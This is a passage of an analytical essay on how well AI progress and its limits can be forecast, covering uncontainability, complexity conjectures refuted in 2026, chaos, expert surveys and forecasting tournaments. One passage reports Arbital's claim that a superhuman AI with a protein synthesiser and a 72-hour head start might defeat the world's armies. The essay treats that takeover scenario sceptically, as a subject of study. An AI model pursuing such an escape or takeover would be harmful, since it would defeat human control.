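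Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable when a person cannot hold all its options in mind. It notes that such an agent can be worse than people overall and still surprise them if it searches a different part of a large space. The adversary that beat KataGo fits this description, since it would lose to most amateurs.

An agent is strongly uncontainable if it also knows facts that the person lacks. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool his house. He would understand a plan to run river water over the walls. But even if he saw the drawings of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to expect cold air from it, because he does not know that a fluid absorbs heat as it evaporates and releases that heat when a machine compresses it.

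The argument that most real settings are rich rests on how many things in the world affect one another. A 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, researchers at the University of Sussex, is a small example. They used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of the evolved circuits was a radio, which picked up a signal from nearby computers and passed it on. The program had no information about radio and kept whatever scored well, and the researchers had not thought of the computers in the room as part of the problem.

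Arbital estimates at least a one-in-three chance that any given superintelligence would be uncontainable if it had more options than a machine that only reports whether a mathematical statement follows from the standard axioms. The estimate is a judgement with no calculation behind it, but it usefully leaves open the possibility that some such systems are containable.

A sceptic can fairly object that this reasoning excuses any claim. If she doubts that an AI system could cure ageing in a week, a believer can always reply that she is like the 11th-century reader looking at the air conditioner, and no observation would count against that reply. The example is also selected, since we remember the air conditioner because it works. In about 1150 the Indian mathematician Bhāskara described a wheel that was supposed to turn forever. A reader who doubted it would have been right, although nobody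 could yet have explained why.

I think the objection works against predictions of particular feats but not against the general warning. Richness makes it more likely that some unlisted route exists, but it does not make curing ageing in a week more likely than any other marvel. A forecaster can ask whether a feat would violate anything known. A machine that puts out more energy than it takes in would violate a law of physics that has held up for a very long time, but a cure for ageing would violate nothing known, so she can call it hard or slow but has no proof that it is impossible.

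Even in the real world, some problems are not rich. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls on the Moon, but Arbital expresses doubt that any agent could use the effect. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* also excludes problems in which partial progress brings no reward, such as finding the one password among an enormous number that opens a file, when near misses give no hint.

In the 1940s the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a message encrypted with a random, secret key as long as itself, used only once, gives an eavesdropper no information about its content. Every text of that length fits what she intercepts equally well, so greater intelligence doesn't help her. Soviet agencies used this system during the Second World War but reused some of the key pages, so the proof did not apply to those messages, and American codebreakers read part of the traffic.

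### Limits that experts expected

Most limits in computer science have no proof like Shannon's. Researchers instead derive them from plausible conjectures about what algorithms cannot do. Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the most widely used of these conjectures.

In a puzzle called 3-SAT, the solver has n switches and a list of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three named switches is in the position specified for it. The solver must determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps, and cleverer methods had reduced this to roughly 1.31ⁿ. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some fixed ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every such puzzle in 2^(εn) steps. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*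 (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), hundreds if not thousands of published limits on other problems rested on that proposal.

OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm found by one of their models. Both algorithms solve 3-SAT in a number of steps equal to 2 raised to a constant multiple of

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for any ε the algorithms eventually need fewer than 2^(εn) steps. But it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant, the fraction is 0.66 when n is 2^100 and still 0.13 when n is 2^10,000. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates that even an improved version of Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older methods only at about 2^(8.6 billion) switches. The observable universe has around 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm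 did not make any puzzle that someone could write down easier to solve.

The hypothesis had always had doubters. One of them, Ryan Williams of MIT, felt vindicated, according to The News' *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*, while Paturi was surprised. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had proposed a more cautious conjecture, that no algorithm solves such puzzles in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this conjecture, which is also unproved, and Brunner and colleagues showed that many of the old limits still follow from it with a very slightly smaller exponent.

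Two other old conjectures were disproved in the same month, as Aaronson (2026) described on his blog. One said that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the other that finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network takes about n³. Josh Alman and Virginia Williams, using an idea from an Anthropic model, lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. OpenAI's model, by contrast, proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard even to solve approximately. Whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, is still open, and most experts expect the answer to be no.

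According to the disproved conjectures, existing methods were almost the best possible, and each conjecture was wrong by only a small margin. A forecaster who has to rely on an unproved limit is probably safer assuming it could be beaten slightly. She should also assign some probability to a larger failure, because the next error may not be as small.

### A limit that nobody can beat

Matrix multiplication can be done in fewer operations than people expected. The textbook method for multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, of size n by n takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers hoped that it was exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal*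 (2021) described opinions about the exponent as a sense of how the world should be.

By 2025 the record upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent was 2.371339, reached by the laser method, which specialists already knew was close to exhausted. In October 2026 OpenAI's model reached 9/4, or 2.25, by starting from polynomial multiplication instead. Other researchers soon re-proved the result, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) turned it into an explicit algorithm. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) then showed that the new ingredients could not produce anything lower than 9/4. That doesn't rule out a lower exponent by another method, just as the laser method's own barrier didn't rule out 9/4.

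On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method at all can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, outlines the reasoning, which is a proof by contradiction:

1. Take networks that sort a list and check it for repeated entries.
2. If the exponent were below 9/4, one could compress many such networks into a single smaller one.
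3. Repeating the compression would shrink the network below the minimum size that the same paper proves for this kind of checking.

The proof checker Lean has verified the proof of the 2.25 exponent. Aaronson had been more surprised that the exponent was above 2 at all than that it was 2.25, because proofs that every possible algorithm must be slow are so rare. The verified proof contradicts a mathematician's September preprint, which had put the exponent at 2.

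The minimum size in the third step was itself a discovery. Specialists had been looking for a limit of that kind, one that grows faster than the length of the list, since the early 1970s. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports that outside researchers spotted it in the paper's summary and that OpenAI had not noticed it. People can evidently learn what is impossible from a system whose reasoning they have not yet followed, if a checker they trust accepts the proof.

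The 9/4 limit applies to every future system, but only for exact methods that use the four arithmetic operations and treat the entries as unknowns. It does not cover approximate answers, matrices with a special pattern, methods that work on the digits of the entries, or gains from more or faster chips. It also describes growth as the grids get large. For each size n, OpenAI's paper gives a lower bound of half of n^(9/4), rounded up, on the number of multiplications and divisions that involve the entries. For 4-by-4 grids the lower bound is 12, and the best known method, which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found in 2025, uses 48. The theorem does not settle whether a smarter system could find a method that uses 30.

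### Chaos

Physical prediction has a limit that comes from measurement. In a chaotic system small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by δ, her error after time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. Her forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, and solving for the time gives

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The forecast horizon grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so better instruments extend it only modestly. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Then the error growth rate λ is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per day. Making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by ln(1000) / 0.35, or about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more.

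In the real atmosphere, better measurement extends forecasts by less and less, because small swirls of air change faster than large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz worked out the consequences in 1969. In the standard theory of turbulence, each time a forecaster halves the size of the smallest swirl she can measure, she gains about 63% as much extra forecast time as the previous halving gave her. Even an endless series of further halvings would add only 0.63 / (1 − 0.63), or about 1.7, times the last gain. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at around two weeks.

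Forecasts had not reached that limit when AI arrived. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). By the formula, an extra day is equivalent to making measurements about 1.4 times more accurate. The meteorologist Michael Lowry found in September 2026 that the model had predicted storms' paths up to 30% better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at five days, but had only matched them on storm strength. In 2020, a forecaster could safely have ruled out a system that would name the day a hurricane would hit Miami nine months ahead, but would have been wrong to rule out one that predicted five-day tracks much better.

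Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. Someone who can keep making small corrections needs to predict only a short way ahead, and can use the system's sensitivity to small pushes to steer it. In the early 1980s, NASA's controllers used little fuel to send an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, past the Moon several times and out to a comet, because small early changes to its path produced large changes later.

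### Is there a ceiling on forecasting world events?

Elections and wars have no equation like the one for weather errors, and forecasters disagree about how predictable they are. If an event has a true chance p of happening, given everything anyone could find out, the best possible Brier score for it averages p(1 − p). The ceiling on skill is the average of this figure over all the questions, but nobody knows the true chances needed to calculate it.

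Daniel Reeves thinks human forecasters may already be close to the limit of what can be predicted. He relies on a study he co-wrote in 2010, in which prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on films' box-office takings. If so much collective effort adds so little, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander disputed this in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on Astral Codex Ten. The percentages measure the typical size of a forecast's error, and he argued that they look small partly because of what Reeves compared. For sports, knowing the teams' records improved on knowing only who was at home by 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4, half as much. Leagues also keep sport unpredictable by using salary caps and player drafts to even out the teams, since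 few people would watch a contest whose winner they already knew.

World events do seem easier to forecast than sport. Alexander compares forecasters with someone who always answers 50% and so scores 0.25. The sports markets did about 0.04 better than that, and professional forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, did about 0.13 better on questions that were mostly geopolitical. Their average scores were therefore about 0.21 and 0.12, which a calibrated forecaster would get by giving every event 70% in sport and 86% in world affairs. Some of the difference comes from the choice of questions, because many geopolitical questions are easy.

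Alexander estimated how good AI might get at forecasting, on a scale where an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster 100. He put the best AI forecasters at 30, professional superforecasters at 35 and the best human team, under ideal conditions, at 40 to 50. If AI improved on the best humans by as much as Reeves's markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. If it improved on Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, by as much as Samotsvety claims to have improved on the best of 2010, it would reach 65. He gave about a 70% chance that AI would pull far ahead of the top humans and a 30% chance that it would plateau near their level.

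Both estimates use the size of a past step and assume that another like it is available, which is the point in dispute. They still weaken Reeves's case, because even gains as small as his would put AI above any human team. Alexander also suggests that a genius who understood AI and economics could know almost everything relevant to whether AI will take most jobs by 2050. This seems too strong, because the answer depends partly on laws that nobody has drafted and on the people who will vote for them.

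### Limits from the outside world

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei borrowed an idea from economics to describe what intelligence cannot do alone. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, more pilots add little. Amodei proposed asking the same question about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra thinking achieves when everything else stays fixed. The limits he listed include the speed at which cells grow, data that do not exist yet, laws and habits that slow things down, and the unpredictability of chaotic systems. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

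If a fraction s of a project's time goes on steps that no amount of thinking can shorten, the whole project can go at most 1/s times faster. Even unlimited intelligence could speed it up at most tenfold if a tenth of the present time were fixed, and at most twofold if half were. Most of the disagreement is about s, which Amodei thinks falls over time as smarter systems find better experiments and ways around the obstacles.

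*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) made an earlier, more sweeping argument that a sudden explosion of intelligence is so unlikely that people should worry about other things. Benthall reasoned that a machine could improve its own predictions by calculating more accurately, until its calculations were perfect, or faster, up to the speed of its hardware. It could not improve its starting assumptions except by learning. That left better data, which have to come from outside the machine.

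His limits are real, but he did not show that they are near. Companies also spend heavily to keep supplying hardware and data. Some valuable work needs no new data. OpenAI's October release contained solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems, about a tenth of those its model had tried. Aaronson reported that each took an average of about three hours of heavy computing. The returns to intelligence in mathematics are evidently still high.

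The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the concern should be power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Humans became powerful through tools and organisation while their brains stayed much the same, and people can decide how much access and authority to give a machine. They also expected AI to spread slowly, as electricity did in factories, where the gains came only after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work. They predicted that AI would not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools. AI forecasters are now close to professionals, so that prediction should soon be properly tested.

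Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was spreading much faster than earlier technologies had, and that professionals were already using it in sensitive work. This answers the point about speed well, but it is a weaker answer to the point about authority, since a doctor who consults a chatbot still signs the prescription. Even so, the doctor can gradually lose that authority by no longer checking the chatbot's advice.

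Arbital makes a bolder claim, that a strongly superhuman system could win from a position of great material weakness. It compares this to a Go program beating the best human player despite a two-stone handicap, and suggests that such a system might defeat the world's armies if it had a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour head start. Shin Jin-seo has since won his match against KataGo at that handicap. This doesn't refute the claim, because a stronger program may yet win, but it illustrates how hard it is to predict how much a given advantage will help. There are no past contests between an AI system and a government to learn from, so any estimate has to start from what the system would physically need, who controls those resources, and how long it would take to get them.

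## How well experts have judged AI

Most such estimates come from specialists, and enough of their past predictions about AI have come due for outsiders to judge how good they are. How far to trust an expert's intuition depends partly on the subject. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to this view from opposite directions. Kahneman had documented systematic errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition becomes reliable when two conditions hold:

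- the surroundings are regular, so that the signs an expert can see go reliably with particular outcomes
- the expert has practised for a long time with quick, clear feedback

Chess masters meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast politics many years ahead do not, however experienced they are. Kahneman and Klein also warned that feeling confident is no evidence of being right, and that one person can be skilled at some parts of a job and unskilled at others.

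AI researchers who train models find out within days whether a change helped, and can develop a sound feel for which changes will. They get no such feedback when they predict the date of human-level AI. Forecasts of next year's test scores fall in between, since scores have risen fairly steadily and the results arrive within months. We should therefore expect experts to forecast next year's scores tolerably well but to have no reliable intuition about the date of human-level AI.

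### Surveys about distant dates

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions, dating back to around 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. A date about 20 years away is near enough to interest people but far enough off that the prediction won't soon be proved wrong.

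Since 2016 the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, gives the median answers from all four rounds.

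| Survey | Median year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Sarma and colleagues leave open whether these researchers were responding to evidence or had drifted into the old habit of saying "about 20 years". It seems more likely that they were responding to ChatGPT, which came out after the 2022 survey, and the systems that followed it. The last two answers do fall inside the 15-to-25-year window, but the habit would push the predicted date back by a year every year, and the date instead moved 17 years earlier between 2022 and 2024.

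The wording of a question has changed experts' forecasts more than two years of AI progress did. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the median answer for when they could do every task. Occupations are made of tasks, so the dates ought to be close, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. It suspects that researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less.

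AI reached one of the survey's milestones almost three decades early. Researchers had estimated when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The 2023 survey's estimate was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. In December 2024 the median was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* by the AI writer Todd (2026). So researchers had become more optimistic about AI in general but slightly less so about mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

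### The 2022 tournament

Participants cannot learn much from surveys that ask about the 2040s. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, also included nearer questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022 it brought together 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They worked through four stages, and the institute rewarded both accuracy and written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, according to its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

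By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table lists the probabilities that participants had given to results AI systems later achieved, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
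| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% received Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 for a guess of 50%. One bad score proves little, and the four misses are closer to one large mistake about how fast language models would improve, because that improvement lay behind all of them.

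The specialists did better on AI, but perhaps only because people expect fast change in their own field. That tendency made their forecasts on climate technology less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

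Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change works well for such questions but would have done very badly on the AI scores, so its overall success is no reason to use it for AI.

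Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over the typical individual. That was enough to edge ahead of the "no change" rule, but not of the trend. The gain comes from errors that cancel, and for a simple average some algebra gives its exact size:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

Here the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own average. Suppose three people forecast a test score as 20, 30 and 40, which gives a spread of about 67. If the result is 35, their average squared error is 92 and the squared error of their average is 25. If the result is 90, those figures are 3,667 and 3,600. Averaging forecasts therefore removes much of the error when people err in different directions, but almost none of it when they are all too low, as most forecasters were about AI.

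The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term dangers deserve more weight. It compared each person's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the chance of various catastrophes by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. This may be partly because so few questions had closed. The next batch comes due in 2030, and until then, a good short-run record gives little reason to trust someone's estimate of the risk of human extinction over anyone else's.

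### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people new questions every month and will run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, they are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in policy research. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. Because the membership is stable, we can see which people change their minds and whether they were right to.

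Experts' forecasts differed little by field. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than engineers. The variation in the forecasts came about equally from disagreement between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty.

The institute first announced that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of very rapid AI progress by 2030. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched reality. That share can differ from the scenario's probability, because a person could be certain that 30% of the panel will choose the scenario and also certain that it will not have happened. The institute corrected the wording.

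The panel's near-term forecasts have mostly been too low. Towards the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard programming problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro test during 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each one moves the score by almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

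In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any system would have at 80% success by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports that the superforecasters, who had been the sceptics in 2022, now expected systems to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Since the previous summer, the superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as the experts had.

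In October 2026, Todd, who is on the panel, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, he had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

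Todd thinks AI company leaders erred the other way, but only slightly. He suggests that reading their "in six months" as "in six to 18 months" would have worked well. This rule fits the past 18 months, but he chose it after seeing them. It also would not have made every leader's forecast accurate. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. Todd notes that most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

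### One forecast worked through

A forecast can be accurate for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The panel estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Dan Mayland explains how he arrived at 2%, 40% and 80% in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

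He began with the word "solved". The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, and its rules have three requirements:

1. A qualifying outlet has published the solution.
2. At least two years have passed since then.
3. Mathematicians have generally accepted it.

The answer could be yes by the end of 2027 only if someone published before the end of 2025 and the institute approved the work almost at once. Mayland thought the chance of that was negligible, so his 2% was a judgement about the waiting period.

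Mayland needed a view of AI for the later dates. The record of the Millennium problems was discouraging, since mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, and the Clay institute had taken seven years after publication to announce the prize. But Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. He gave the remark more weight than anything else and arrived at 40% for 2030, about double the medians of the experts and the other superforecasters.

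The experts' median was 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Experts who gave low probabilities often cited the two-year rule. Others argued that language models could only recombine known techniques and that the problems needed new concepts, or that an olympiad question for gifted teenagers has little in common with a problem that can take a whole career. One expert cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to any of the problems.

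OpenAI's solution to Navier–Stokes came 15 months after that remark and about 20 months after Hassabis spoke. He was nearly right about the timing, though a rival solved the problem before his company did. The sceptics who reasoned from the nature of the problems were wrong about the mathematics, but those who reasoned from the prize rules will almost certainly be right about the question, because the two-year wait cannot end before September 2028.

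The scoring doesn't distinguish between these reasons. If the 2027 question closes as "no", Mayland's 2% gets a Brier score of 0.02², or 0.0004, and the median expert's 10% gets 0.01. Someone who foresaw the breakthrough but overlooked the rules and answered 95% would score 0.90. Todd gave AI a 7% chance by December 2027 and calls that "woefully off". That is a fair criticism with regard to the mathematics, but a 7% forecast would score very well under the panel's rules. A planner who had read the 2% as a statement about what AI could do by 2027 would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even though the forecast was good.

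Mayland's 40% forecast for 2030 is still undecided. The outcome now depends on how quickly mathematicians and the Clay Institute review the solution. If they take as long as they did with the Poincaré conjecture, the answer for 2030 will also be "no".

### Good forecasts, and errors in the other direction

Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the median answers with the results.

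| Question | Latest figure when asked | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
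| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks remarkably accurate, but many respondents answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. Still, the respondents forecast test scores well a year ahead, as one would expect from the conditions for expertise. They were also an unusual group, since AI Digest had recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this sooner were no more accurate than those who expected it later, which agrees with the tournament's finding that short-run skill and long-run opinion are unrelated.

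Their worst miss was revenue. Many assumed that it would double or triple in a year, and the survey had given them a partly outdated starting figure. Even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, a threefold rise would have given only $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. The forecasters also expected public worry about AI to rise much more than it did. Test scores were little help in predicting how much customers would pay or what voters would care about.

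The best-known overestimate of AI's usefulness comes from a randomised trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when AI was allowed. Economists whom METR asked had predicted a 39% time saving, and machine-learning specialists had predicted 38%.

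These programmers had plenty of practice but poor feedback. Typing less may feel like going faster, and someone who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it, so the trial had to create that comparison.

METR's first trial measured the effect of early-2025 AI tools on programmers working on code they knew very well. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, though the margin of error included no change. METR considered this figure unreliable because many programmers had declined to submit tasks they did not want to do without AI, and those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most.

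By November 2026 METR was measuring the pace of AI development at Anthropic. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks there and concluded that development, judged by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding things up. It also reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Nobody randomly assigned Anthropic's researchers to work without AI either, so the estimate is much weaker evidence than a trial, though better than the staff's own impressions.

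### Why experts went wrong

In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster improvement since 2024 would last, so several forecasters hedged between the old rate of progress and the new one. Todd says his forecasts often ended up halfway between the two. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but it produces forecasts that are too low if the faster rate continues. Todd also misjudged scores that grow exponentially, which is a common mistake.

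Some forecasters also went wrong by reasoning from companies' motives. Epoch AI found that respondents who guessed too low on Cybench had often expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since skill at breaking into computers would bring unwelcome attention. The companies published them anyway. It was also natural to suspect Hassabis's remark about a Millennium problem, because company leaders gain from excitement. But a person with a motive to exaggerate may know things that others do not, so it is better to check how that person's earlier claims turned out than to ignore the new one.

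Probably the most important error is judging what is hard for a machine by what is hard for people. Human abilities tend to come together, so someone who can do advanced calculus can almost certainly add fractions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how far people reason this way about AI. They showed participants whether a language model had answered one question correctly, asked whether it would get a different one right, and collected about 19,000 of these guesses across 79 kinds of task. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a smaller one on the questions people chose to give it, because people had seen it succeed and trusted it on questions it got wrong.

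Those models are long out of date, but the habit causes mistakes in both directions. Some of the panel's experts had reasoned that a problem that defeats the best mathematicians for a century must be out of reach for a system that still makes silly errors. Mayland guarded against this by reminding himself of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

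### What experts are good for

Experts' forecasts of measurable results about a year ahead are useful if they are pooled and readers remember that pooled forecasts have recently underestimated AI. Most people do not need a famous forecaster for this, and humans may soon have no edge over AI forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that professional forecasters beat the best AI forecasters by a margin too small to be significant.

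Specialists add more when they explain how something works. Mayland's best contribution was to read the rules of a prize. Anyone who knew how RE-Bench calculates its scores could tell that the highest possible average was about 1.82, yet some AI Digest respondents forecast a higher one. Specialists can also judge a result after it arrives. Under the panel's question, five mathematicians from the relevant field would decide whether AI had "substantially" assisted with a Millennium problem. They would have to agree that the AI's part was original and important and that the solution probably could not have existed without it.

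The panel's median probability that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by 2040 was 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. A planner who looked only at the median would miss how much well-informed people disagreed.

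## Extending trends

Extending the current trend was one of the two simple rules that individual forecasters failed to beat in the 2022 tournament. It requires no opinion about how the next advance will happen, which makes it a natural way to produce structural forecasts about systems that may outthink the forecaster. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose something to measure.
2. Choose a scale on which it has grown steadily.
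3. Fit a line to the past measurements.
4. Extend the line.
5. State how wrong the result could be.

### Timing tasks with people

The best-known trend in AI is in METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure because ordinary test scores are hard to relate to what people do.

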